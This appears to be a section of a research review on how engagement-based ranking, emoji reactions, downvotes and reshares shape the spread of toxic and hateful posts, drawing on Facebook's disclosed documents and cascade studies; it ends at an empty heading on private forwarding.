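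### Engagement and approval

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 American adults to test whether a drop in platform use after toxic posts are removed means that people liked those posts. Each participant copied out the text of two social media posts as practice for a possible paid job. The second post came in a toxic or a milder version, chosen at random, and a link below it opened the comments. Participants earned nothing for opening them and it took time, but the toxic versions raised the share who did so by 6.1 percentage points. The average across all versions was 34%.

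The researchers then asked how much money each participant would want for copying out 100 more posts. People who had enjoyed the toxic version should have been willing to do it for less, but they were not. There were two kinds of toxic post, and people responded to them differently:

| | Profane insult | Hateful post |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share who opened the comments | +2.8 points (not significant) | +9.4 points |
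| Change in the payment people asked for | no clear change | +$0.62 |
| Entertainment rating out of 100, milder version | 34 | 35 |
| Entertainment rating out of 100, toxic version | 39 | 24 |

The hateful post attracted the most extra clicks, even though people found it less entertaining than the mild version. They also asked for slightly more money to read similar posts, although this difference was not significant among participants who passed every comprehension check. The researchers suggest that someone can dislike a toxic post and still be unable to resist reading the comments or replying. Showing that person more such posts would then increase their engagement but leave them worse off.

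Other research has found the same gap between what people engage with and what they approve of. Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The psychology of virality*, use the term "the paradox of virality" for the finding that widely shared content is often not widely liked. In surveys cited by Rathje and colleagues, people say they do not want political leaders to express hostility towards the other party, yet posts about the other party are shared most. The same paper recounts a New York Times report on research inside Facebook, which found that posts users had rated "bad for the world" received more engagement than others. When Facebook tested moving such posts down the feed, engagement fell, and the company decided not to adopt the change.

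Sharing can also be a poor guide to how much people care about a cause. PsyPost's *moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 1.2 million X posts linking to Change.org petitions. Outrage helped the petitions spread but did not always bring in more signatures.

In a survey at the end of the browser experiment, participants who had seen fewer toxic posts for six weeks did not report significantly greater well-being than the control group, nor did they value the extension more. Only about half of the participants answered the survey, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

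The results suggest that platforms have a conflict of interest. A platform that hides toxic posts shows fewer advertisements, so it loses money unless advertisers will pay more for a less toxic setting. Some of the benefit may also go to other sites. In the browser experiment, participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social media such as Reddit. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that platforms may do less about toxicity than would be best for society. In ProMarket, Jiménez-Durán suggests that regulators could monitor which measures of engagement a ranking optimises and how well they match users' long-term welfare.

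### Hatred of protected groups

Most of this evidence is about toxic speech or hostility between political parties, so it may not apply to hate speech. Detoxify does detect some hateful posts without slurs, such as "Women are not as smart as men", which scored 0.63, more than twice the cut-off. But the extension hid 6.6% of all content, while only 0.7% of the random tweets in *HateDay* were hateful and offensive ones were far more common. So most of what it hid was probably rude rather than hateful, and its effect on time and advertising could come entirely from hiding ordinary insults.

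The hateful post in the survey experiment is more direct evidence. It declared hatred of Black people, and the milder version was the same sentence with "Mondays" in place of the group. This changed the subject from race to the working week, so some people may have opened the comments because the topic was more serious. Others may have wanted to see whether anyone had objected. The result also depends on a single post in an artificial task that measured curiosity about the comments, not willingness to share hatred.

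Moral language in a post may also contribute to hate speech in the replies. The University of Giessen's *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* summarises an analysis of three sets of tweets, from politics, news media and activism. In all three, posts with more moralised language tended to draw more hate speech in reply. A ranking that rewards replies could therefore favour posts that attract hateful replies, even when the posts attack nobody.

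## What do likes, emoji reactions and downvotes do?

When someone reacts to a post, the platform can use the reaction to rank it, the author sees how one more person responded, and other readers see the updated total. Each of these effects can encourage hostility in a different way. Facebook is the best-documented case because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021.

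### Facebook's 2018 formula

Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button in February 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". In late 2017 it was preparing a new ranking system and planned to count each emoji as five likes. One employee asked on an internal message board whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, the employee wrote, but one headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would probably get angry faces and therefore be shown more widely. Colleagues answered that this was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote posts designed to attract engagement.

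*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the new system as a way to bring friends and family closer together and improve users' well-being. Internal documents also describe a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

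The company responded with a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave points to each kind of response. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff had little over a month to choose the points. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments that gave some people slightly more likes or comments, and estimated how many extra posts those people would write as a result. The points therefore partly reflected how much each response encouraged people to keep posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document did not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

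| Response | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 (Metz); 5, or 30 if "significant" (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it contained at least five different words or symbols. It then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It arranged the News Feed, its main feed, to produce as many points as possible.

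Suppose Facebook expects a friend's holiday photograph to get 60 likes, 8 hearts and 4 significant comments, all from close friends. That comes to 60 + 40 + 120 = 220 points, if close friends' responses count in full. It expects a party's attack on its rivals to get 20 likes, 50 angry faces and 40 significant comments, all between strangers. The total is 20 + 250 + 1,200 = 1,470, and the multiplier of 0.3 reduces it to 441, still twice the score of the photograph. (These numbers of responses are invented.)

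The change succeeded on several of Facebook's own measures. Metz reports that likes and comments between users increased in 2018, along with revenue and daily users. Hagey and Horwitz found that it also had some benefits for users, who considered posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had become worse. In an internal memo in November 2018, Facebook staff asked whether the company rewarded outrage. They reported that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and sites.

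*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, uses a mathematical model in which users' behaviour and a post's visibility affect each other. In the model, misinformation spreads more when the ranking gives more weight to likes or reshares. The model is not about hate speech, but a similar feedback loop could arise for any kind of post that attracts many reactions.

### How the angry reaction lost its weight

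By April 2019, one Facebook employee was collecting evidence that politicians were using anger reactions as a weapon. A study that November found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political and health misinformation, and on what the company called civic toxicity, than on other political and health posts. A July 2020 report again found angry and laughing reactions "highly prevalent" on toxic posts and misinformation. Facebook's civic toxicity category covered hostile political content in general, so these findings don't measure hate speech.

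The angry face also misled people who wanted to see less of something. When a user asked for a dislike button, Zuckerberg replied in a public comment, "You can use the angry face." A Facebook researcher pointed out in December 2019 that using it did the opposite of what the user wanted. At that time, Facebook counted an angry reaction four times as much as a like when deciding whether to show the person more such content.

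Facebook reduced the weight in stages:

| Period | Like | Angry | Haha, wow, sad | Love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2018 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Late 2019 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From about October 2020 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For two years the company kept the weights of all emoji reactions equal when it cut them. One researcher explained in January 2020 that colleagues were cautious about "imposing judgement on different emotions' values". Equal weights were also a judgement, because the company was treating a furious response to a post as a reason to show it to more people. Public relations played a part in the final decision. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for "angry" would be easier to defend to outsiders.

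The disclosed documents also include a test that used p(anger), presumably the predicted probability of an angry reaction, to reduce the effect of such reactions on ranking. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list it alongside a plan to stop counting bullying comments as meaningful interactions. Without that change, an insult would earn as many points as a sympathetic comment of the same length.

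After Facebook set the weight of the anger reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, an essay that draws on the Washington Post's reporting. Staff had debated the change for more than a year, but the Post reported that people used Facebook as much afterwards as before. These outcomes don't measure hate speech, and they may not be due to the anger weight alone, because Facebook changed the weights of other emojis in the same overhaul and planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

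The overhaul also left comments in place as a larger source of points. In the example above, most of the score for the party's attack comes from strangers arguing in the comments. If comments still count for 30, removing the 50 angry faces lowers the score from 441 points to 366, a fall of 17%.

Facebook disputes that its formula was to blame for hostility. A spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 system was not a "sea change", since the company had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking. In a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company conceded that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It added that its tools for removing and demoting content had reduced the prevalence of hate speech, which Facebook measures as a share of content views, to about 0.05%. This low figure doesn't settle whether the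 formula helped hateful posts, because better removal could reduce the total even while the ranking favoured the hateful posts that remained.

The formula came up again in court in 2026, when New Mexico took Meta, Facebook's parent company, to trial over child safety. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) followed a jury trial from February to March and a second phase before a judge in May. In the first phase, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, testified that Meta used the term "meaningful social interactions" to track engagement and that this misled users, as Hughes (2026) reported in *For Meta, ‘meaningful’ interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*. According to Salvatore (2026), in *Meta's Algorithm Needs Revamps, Judge Hears In $3.7B Trial*, an expert in the second phase asked the judge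 to make Meta prioritize safety as much as engagement when it recommends content to minors. The case concerned harm to young people, not hate speech, but the proposal would apply to the same kind of formula.

### Likes as a reward

Reactions can also change what people write. Psychologists use the term reinforcement learning for the process by which people repeat actions that have brought rewards. In a simple version, a person updates their expectation after every post:

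new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (likes received − old expectation)

Someone might expect 5 likes from any post and have a learning rate of 0.2, meaning they adjust their expectation by 20% of the difference between the likes they get and the likes they expected. If an angry post then gets 25 likes, they will expect 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 likes from the next angry post, but still only 5 from a calm one. Ranking can create this difference even if readers are equally likely to like either post, because showing the angry post to five times as many people may bring it five times as many likes.

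Meta's researchers found internally that people who post are likely to "associate the act of posting with feedback" and return to the site for more, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. In recorded testimony, Zuckerberg agreed that the researchers appeared to be saying this but was not sure it worked that way in practice.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes and retweets teach people to express outrage. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at something the writer considers a moral wrong. They then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When a person's outraged tweets got more likes and retweets than usual, that person tended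 to express more outrage the next day. The effect was small. Someone who usually got 5 likes and retweets but got 10 for an outraged tweet would be expected to express 2% to 3% more outrage the next day.

The team also ran two experiments in which 240 people in total chose what to post on a mock version of Twitter. Participants learned to choose outraged posts when those got more approval, which supports the view that feedback caused the change on the real platform. They also adapted to the tone of the posts around them. On Twitter, people in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage but were less sensitive to likes, perhaps because they could already tell from the posts they read what their friends expected.

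Outrage is not always toxic or hateful. For example, "It is a disgrace that this hospital turned her away" expresses outrage that many people would consider justified. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring toxic speech in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*. They scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found that incivility had increased by 23% in about a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and politicians who got more likes and retweets for uncivil tweets later posted more of them. Because this was not an experiment, other events may have contributed to both the approval and the later incivility.

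### Do people post hate for approval?

In *Social media and online hate* (2022), the communication researcher Joseph Walther extends this idea to hate speech. He argues that people who post hateful messages are often less interested in upsetting their targets than in winning approval from others who share their hatred. This could explain why people post slurs about a minority on sites that few of its members use. If the theory is right, people whose hateful messages get more approval should post more of them, and their messages should become more extreme. Researchers can test both predictions with data on likes.

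In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, Markowitz and Taylor (2025) tested these predictions on about 110 million posts from 2018 to 2021 on Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. The number of upvotes on a hateful post did not predict how much hate speech its author used in the next post, or over periods ranging from the next week to the next six months.

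This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which each extra upvote leads to more hate, but it does not rule out a broader version. Where hateful posts are common, newcomers can see that others accept them before receiving any upvotes. The finding by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues that likes mattered less in extreme networks fits this explanation. People may also care more about friendly replies, new followers or praise from a few particular users than about total upvotes. A test on a mainstream platform, where hateful posters are less sure of a welcome, could have a different result.

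### Changes in what people choose to post

Even a small effect on each author could matter if it changes what everyone else reads. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn what will spread from the messages that engagement-based ranking rewards, and that this changes the supply of posts over time. An experiment that gives some users a different feed for a few weeks could easily miss this change, since both groups would be reading posts by authors who had already adapted to the usual ranking.

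In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) review research on misinformation and conclude that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts bring likes, and that sharing such posts can become a habit. The disclosed Facebook documents suggest that professional authors responded to rewards similarly, with hostile as well as false content.

In 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The light-hearted list received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. Facebook's ranking rewarded these arguments, while articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

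Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019, company researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

These statements are useful because the parties were describing their own decisions, including unflattering ones. They are weak as measurements because the Polish figure is one unnamed team's estimate, and parties that run negative campaigns have a reason to blame Facebook. Negative posts also include fair criticism of a government's record. The accounts make it plausible that the formula increased hostility between parties, but they contain little evidence about hatred of protected groups.

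### Laughing at people

A reaction can itself be an attack. Suppose a mosque posts a funeral notice for a member who died in an arson attack, and 200 strangers respond with the laughing emoji. The family can see the count under the notice and open a list of who laughed. Each of those strangers has mocked the dead man with a single tap, without writing anything that others could quote or challenge.

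Ridicule through emoji reactions is hard to moderate. A text classifier has no text to score, because the insult comes from putting a harmless emoji on a sad post. The same emoji would be friendly on a joke. To address this, a platform would have to judge each reaction together with the post, or let users turn off particular reactions to their posts.

Facebook staff had noticed the problem by December 2019. Metz describes an internal note in which an employee warned that people in Myanmar saw "haha" reactions as insulting when the post was not meant to be funny. The note included a translated Burmese cartoon in which someone loses a year of education for reacting with "haha" to all of another person's posts. Such a misunderstanding was especially serious in Myanmar because hate speech on Facebook had already had deadly consequences there.

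Elsewhere, too, "haha" reactions often signalled contempt. The July 2020 report found that "haha" was the most common reaction on political and civic posts. The more "haha" reactions a post received, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. This finding covers political posts in general, and some of them surely deserved to be laughed at. There is much less evidence on how often people use the emoji to mock minorities.

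Under the 2018 formula, the laughter also helped to spread the post. The 200 laughing reactions to the funeral notice would have counted for as much as 1,000 likes, before any reduction for reactions from strangers. The notice could have reached more people inclined to laugh at it. The 2020 overhaul reduced the weight of "haha" to that of an ordinary like, so mockery still counted in a post's favour.

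### Downvotes

A downvote differs from an angry face because it normally pushes a post down. Reddit, a collection of discussion forums called subreddits, has let users vote posts and comments up or down since 2005. The ranking code that Reddit published until 2017 scored a post with more upvotes than downvotes roughly like this:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (time of posting in seconds ÷ 45,000)

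A post with 110 upvotes and 10 downvotes has a net total of 100, so its votes add 2 to the score. If another 90 people downvote it, the net total falls to 10 and the votes add 1. This lowers the score as much as if the post were 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) older. On Facebook in 2018, 90 "angry" reactions from people who disliked a post would have raised its score instead.

Downvotes can therefore limit how many people see a hostile post, but they may not improve its author's behaviour. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) examined this using 42 million comments and 114 million votes from four websites: CNN, the conservative news site Breitbart, the games site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. Downvoted comments are often worse to begin with, so to separate the effect of the votes from the quality of the comments, the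 researchers matched pairs of commenters with similar histories whose comments were of similar quality, judging by their text. One commenter in each pair had received a good response and the other a bad one.

People whose comments were downvoted went on to write more comments, of lower quality. They also became more likely to downvote others, which could spread the effect to new people. Upvotes did not noticeably improve people's writing. People who received no votes were the most likely to leave.

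These results suggest that downvotes can provoke the people they are supposed to discourage. However, Cheng and colleagues measured the quality of comments, not toxicity or hate speech, and a low-quality comment may be pointless without being toxic or hateful. Matching also cannot remove every difference between two authors. If one had written in a sneering tone that the quality measure did not capture, that tone could explain both the downvotes and the worse comments that followed.

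Research on whole forums is more favourable to voting. *Upvotes? Downvotes? No Votes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) analysed 155 million comments posted between 2010 and 2018 in 55 political subreddits, comparing those with both kinds of vote, only upvotes, or no votes. Discussion in subreddits without votes was the most demagogic, meaning that it relied most on setting an in-group against an out-group. Discussion was more reasoned and civil in subreddits with upvotes alone or both kinds of vote. Moderators usually chose these settings, so the subreddits may have differed in other ways. The result is better evidence for having some kind of voting than for having downvotes in particular.

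Both studies can be right, because downvotes may make an author angrier while other readers see less of what that author writes. Whether hostility falls overall depends on how strongly the site demotes unpopular comments and how many people respond to downvotes by posting more.

The effect of voting also depends on who votes. In *#Gamergate and The Fappening* (2017), Adrienne Massanari argues that Reddit's voting system and culture helped support communities that harassed women. Where most members share a prejudice, they can upvote hateful comments and bury objections. People can also use disapproval buttons to harass someone. When YouTube hid dislike counts from the public in 2021, it said an experiment with hiding them had reduced coordinated attacks in which people tried to drive up a video's dislikes. Viewers could still dislike videos, and YouTube could still use those dislikes to choose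 their recommendations.

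## Do reshares carry hate further than other content?

When someone reshares a post, it reaches their audience, some of whom may reshare it too. Researchers call the tree of reshares from one original post a cascade. Several studies have found larger cascades for hateful posts, or for posts by hateful people. Their findings differ on whether the content explains this or whether hateful authors just have more eager and better-connected followers.

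### How a cascade grows

Suppose every post or reshare reaches 100 new people, and each of them reshares it with probability 0.008. The original post then leads to 100 × 0.008 = 0.8 reshares on average. Those lead to another 0.64, then 0.512, and so on. The total is:

expected cascade size = 1 ÷ (1 − audience × probability of resharing)

| Probability of resharing | Average reshares per post | Expected cascade size, including the original |
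|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.0095 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.0099 | 0.99 | 100 |

A reshare probability of 0.0095 is only 19% higher than one of 0.008, but it makes the expected cascade four times as large. The middle column shows the reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for diseases. When it is above 1, each round of sharing tends to be larger than the last, and the cascade can grow until it runs out of new people to reach.

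These figures are averages. At a probability of 0.008, about 45% of posts would get no reshares, while a few would get very many. A handful of widely reshared posts can therefore determine a study's result.

How far a post spreads depends as much on the size of its audience as on people's willingness to share it. Showing each reshare to 119 people instead of 100 has the same effect as raising the probability that each viewer reshares it from 0.008 to 0.0095. A large cascade could mean that readers liked the post, that its author had well-connected followers, or that the platform's ranking showed it to more people. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) raises this problem for research on misinformation, where sharing records reflect both what people choose to share and what the ranking system shows them.

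The comparison with disease also has limits, because people can add hostility of their own. In *Modelling the Spread of Toxicity and Exploring its Mitigation*, Vaidya, Bhagat and colleagues (2025) compared the toxicity of people's posts with that of the accounts around them on Twitter, Gab and the Indian platform Koo. Most people were about as toxic as their surroundings, but some were much more toxic and others much less. Some people moved between these categories in no fixed order, unlike patients who fall ill and then recover.

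### Hateful and ordinary tweets

The largest reported difference comes from Maarouf, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media*. They reconstructed the reshare cascades of 25,219 English tweets, each labelled by five crowdworkers. In 991 cases, a majority labelled the tweet hateful.

| Average per cascade | Hateful tweets | Ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets | 22.1 | 2.7 |
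| Time until the last retweet | 310 hours | 48 hours |
| Structural virality | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Structural virality is the average number of steps between any two posts in a cascade. It is low if everyone reshares the original directly and high if the post passes along chains of people.

The researchers adjusted for differences between authors, such as their follower counts, and between tweets. For an otherwise average author without Twitter's verification badge, whose tweet had no image, link, mention or hashtag, a hateful cascade was about seven times as large as an ordinary one. The paper gives the figure as eight, but its coefficient of 1.941 works out at about seven. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 24 for a verified author, but if hateful tweets were as likely as others to come from verified authors, the sample contained only about 50 hateful tweets from them. Twitter then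 gave the badge to accounts of public interest, and Maarouf and colleagues suggest that prominent people can make hatred seem acceptable. X has since sold verification, so the badge no longer means the same thing.

Mentions and images reduced hateful tweets' advantage. When a hateful tweet and a non-hateful one both mentioned another user and included an image or link, the hateful tweet's cascade was about 2.7 times as large. Mentions may reduce the advantage because an attack on a whole group appeals to more people than an attack on one user.

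Geissler, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Analyzing User Characteristics of Hate Speech Spreaders on Social Media*, used almost the same data, so their study is not independent confirmation. It does contain more detail about the hateful tweets, which made up 4% of the sample and received 33% of the reshares. Nearly all of those reshares went to just 268 tweets:

| Type of tweet | Tweets | Reshares |
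|---|---|---|
| Racist and misogynistic | 123 | 15,219 |
| Against Trump and the right | 93 | 6,207 |
| Abusive, with no common target | 36 | 512 |
| Mostly spam | 16 | 51 |

More than a quarter of the "hateful" reshares were of attacks on Donald Trump and the political right. Most of these would probably count as out-group hostility rather than hate speech under the United Nations definition, which does not cover attacks based on political allegiance. The racist and misogynistic tweets still averaged 124 reshares each, so political attacks alone do not explain the result.

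Geissler and colleagues also found that people with newer accounts, fewer posts and fewer friends were more likely to reshare the racist and misogynistic tweets. Those who reshared attacks on Trump and the right tended to have older accounts and more followers. The researchers suggest that people with a reputation to protect avoid open racism but consider political attacks acceptable. However, the data contain only about 1.06 reshares per person, so for most people the estimated probability of resharing hate depends on a single retweet. The profile of a typical resharer may therefore describe the audience of a few viral tweets.

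### The post or its author?

*Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (Goel, Sahnan and colleagues, 2023) found that how far a post spread depended more on who wrote it than on its content. The study covered 32 million posts by 6.8 million users of Twitter, Gab and Reddit. Three existing classifiers scored the posts, and the researchers called a user highly hateful if at least five of that user's posts were flagged.

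On Twitter and Gab, hateful posts did not have significantly larger cascades than other posts. Highly hateful users did. They started 56% of the Twitter cascades with more than 50 reshares, and 88% of those on Gab. On both platforms, their harmless posts tended to have larger cascades than their hateful ones. (The Reddit "cascades" were trees of comments, so they do not measure resharing.)

Goel and colleagues attribute this to echo chambers, groups of like-minded people who mostly engage with one another. Hateful users were well connected within these groups, and other members reshared their posts whether or not the posts were hateful. The researchers warn that lists of popular or trending posts could then show outsiders the posts these groups favour.

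One weakness is that someone who posts all day will reach five flagged posts sooner than someone equally hateful who posts once a week, so the "highly hateful" users may partly be the most active ones. In the study, hatefulness had little connection with follower count or account age, but that does not rule out an effect of activity.

Mathew, Dutt and colleagues (2018), in *Spread of hate speech in online social media*, also compared authors. They collected 21 million posts by 341,000 users of Gab, which promotes itself as a free-speech platform and had few restrictions on hateful posts. To find hateful users, they started with 1,863 people who had each written at least ten posts containing slurs or similar terms, then used the network of reposts to find others closely tied to this group. This gave them 1,055 hateful users to compare with 62,827 others.

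Other researchers often cite this study for the finding that hate spreads farther and faster. The differences were statistically significant but small. Every 100 posts by hateful users attracted an average of 27 resharers, compared with 22 for other users. The largest single cascade started with a user who was not hateful. The method also produced some of this difference, because Mathew and colleagues counted people as hateful partly for reposting hateful users, so hateful users were bound to receive reposts from one another.

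The difference disappeared inside Gab's groups, which people needed approval to join. The average cascade there involved 1.43 users for hateful authors and 1.41 for others. This supports the idea that networks matter, because authors in the same group post to the same audience.

The studies may disagree about hateful posts because they measured them differently. Maarouf and colleagues used human judgements of each tweet, while Goel and colleagues relied on classifiers, whose mistakes could hide a real difference. But Maarouf and colleagues did not adjust for how hateful an author's other posts were. For example, one person with 5,000 followers might write about gardening, while another with the same number has spent years attacking immigrants and has attracted followers who enjoy it. If both post the same slur, the second will probably get far more reshares.

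Maarouf and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn their results on how verification and mentions affect the duration of cascades. They did not apply this test to the claim that hateful tweets get more retweets. Comparing hateful and ordinary posts by the same author would be more informative, although the ranking might still show them to different people. Randomly assigning hateful posts to authors would separate the causes, but it would mean spreading hate speech.

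### Many reshares, few new readers

A post can be reshared many times without reaching a large audience. Masud, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Hate is the New Infodemic*, studied tweets with hashtags trending in India. Hateful tweets received more retweets than others but reached fewer new people, judging by who followed the retweeters. They also got most of their retweets early and then stalled, while other tweets kept spreading slowly.

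The cascade formula assumes that each reshare reaches 100 new people. In a circle of users who follow one another, the tenth reshare might reach only five people who have not seen the post. Resharing can then make hatred look popular within the circle without spreading it much further. But Masud and colleagues estimated exposure from follower lists, which do not include people who saw a tweet because Twitter recommended it.

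Recommendations may matter for some hateful posts. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) examined three widely reshared Bluesky posts that attacked trans people, Muslims and diversity programmes in coded language. The table compares them with a popular entertainment post.

| | Three coded hateful posts | Entertainment post |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the cascade | 2,241 to 2,929 | 3,919 |
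| Longest chain | 4 to 6 steps | 40 steps |
| Reshares directly from the original | 84% to 93% | 26% |
| Most of the cascade that links between followers could explain | 8% to 24% | 87% |

Most people who reshared the hateful posts did not follow anyone who had reshared them earlier. Huang concludes that they probably found the posts through algorithmic feeds, although searches or links from other sites would produce the same pattern. A feed that matches posts to people's past behaviour could show a hateful post directly to sympathetic strangers, without a chain of reshares.

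Huang used a language model to classify the people who reshared six hateful Bluesky posts, based on their profiles and recent posts. For the three coded posts, 97.4% to 99.7% of resharers were classified as hostile to the group or cause under attack. For the other three, which were more explicit, only 0.9% to 20.4% were. The explicit posts drew many objections and spread through chains of 24 to 38 steps. All six came from a search of Bluesky's 2,000 most reshared English posts over 102 days, so they cannot show how often hateful posts succeed, but they suggest that a hateful post's opponents can be responsible for much of its spread.

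### Quote posts

A quote post lets people condemn a post while showing it to their own followers. Suppose 300 people have seen a post that calls refugees vermin. A journalist with 40,000 followers quotes it and adds, "This is disgusting." If a tenth of those followers see the quote, the hateful post gains 4,000 readers, some of whom may agree with it.

Quoting seems to be a way to express disagreement, at least with prominent people. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) found that Twitter users who quoted Joe Biden or Elon Musk almost never retweeted them. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) followed people who used both Twitter and its right-wing rival Gettr, and found that tweets were more toxic when they mentioned accounts that these people tended to quote. But this measures the toxicity of the tweets that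 mention those accounts, and those tweets may have been attacking civil posts.

But many quotes are friendly or neutral. For *Quote RTs on Twitter* (2016), crowdworkers compared political quotes with replies soon after Twitter introduced its quote feature in 2015. They found more agreement and less disagreement in the quotes. The workers often differed in their judgements, and users' habits may have changed since. According to the study, quotes are also much more visible than replies because they appear as ordinary tweets.

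Plain reshares can be hostile too, so it is unsafe to treat every reshare as support. In *Antagonism also Flows through Retweets*, Guerra, Souza and colleagues (2017) analysed five years of Brazilian tweets about politics and sport. Opposing groups sometimes retweeted each other more than they retweeted anyone else, partly to mock old posts that later events had made embarrassing. For example, a fan might retweet a rival's confident prediction just after the rival's team has lost.

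Goel and colleagues counted quotes as reshares, so some of their cascades may be larger because critics quoted the original post. Maarouf and colleagues counted only retweets, so their cascades leave out any readers that hateful tweets gained through quotes. None of the cascade studies measured how many more people saw hateful posts because critics quoted them.

Ranking can add to the problem. Under the weights X published in August 2026, a predicted quote adds five times as much to a post's score as an equally likely repost, and the formula has no separate term for quotes that condemn the post. Li and Gao treat quotes and replies as signs of thoughtful engagement, and propose giving a tweet its full boost only if it is likely to receive enough of them. In a simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, this reduced the exposure of tweets from unreliable sources. It might not work for hate speech, because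 a post that provokes furious quotes and replies would also get the full boost.

### Removing reshares from Facebook

*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when people stop seeing reshares. Academics ran the experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election, as part of a larger project. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 193,880 Facebook users agreed to take part, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. For three months from 24 September, some participants received feeds without reshared posts, while a control group kept the usual feed.

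Reshares normally made up about a quarter of the posts people saw, according to the R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* The other figures below come from Iyer and from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

| Outcome | Effect of removing reshares |
|---|---|
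| Political content in the feed | down by nearly 20% |
| Political news in the feed | down by more than half |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | down by 30.6% |
| Share of the feed posted by friends | down by 10 percentage points |
| Share of the feed from Facebook groups | up by 8 percentage points |
| Time on Facebook | about 5% lower |
| Participants' knowledge of the news | lower |
| Hostility towards the other party | no significant change |
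| Support for political violence | no significant change |

Participants knew less about the news without reshares because reshares had brought them reliable reporting as well as dubious stories. Reshared posts came from reliable sources more often than from untrustworthy ones.

These results provide little evidence about hate speech. The summary from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics gives no figure for uncivil or hateful posts in this experiment, though it does for a companion test of chronological feeds. Hateful posts may not have fallen as much as political news did, because posts from groups filled much of the gap, and a hostile group can supply hateful posts without anyone resharing them. Questions about the rival party also don't measure attitudes to ethnic or religious minorities.

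The lack of change in political attitudes is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) argues that attitudes rarely shift when one source of information changes for a few months. The test also could not show how publishers would change their posts if reshares no longer brought them readers. Ravi Iyer (not the author of the primer) worked on dozens of internal Facebook studies of ranking, so he is well informed but also has a stake in the argument. He and Schroeder write that, in research inside and outside the company, reshared content tended to be more divisive than other content.

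### Long chains and private forwarding

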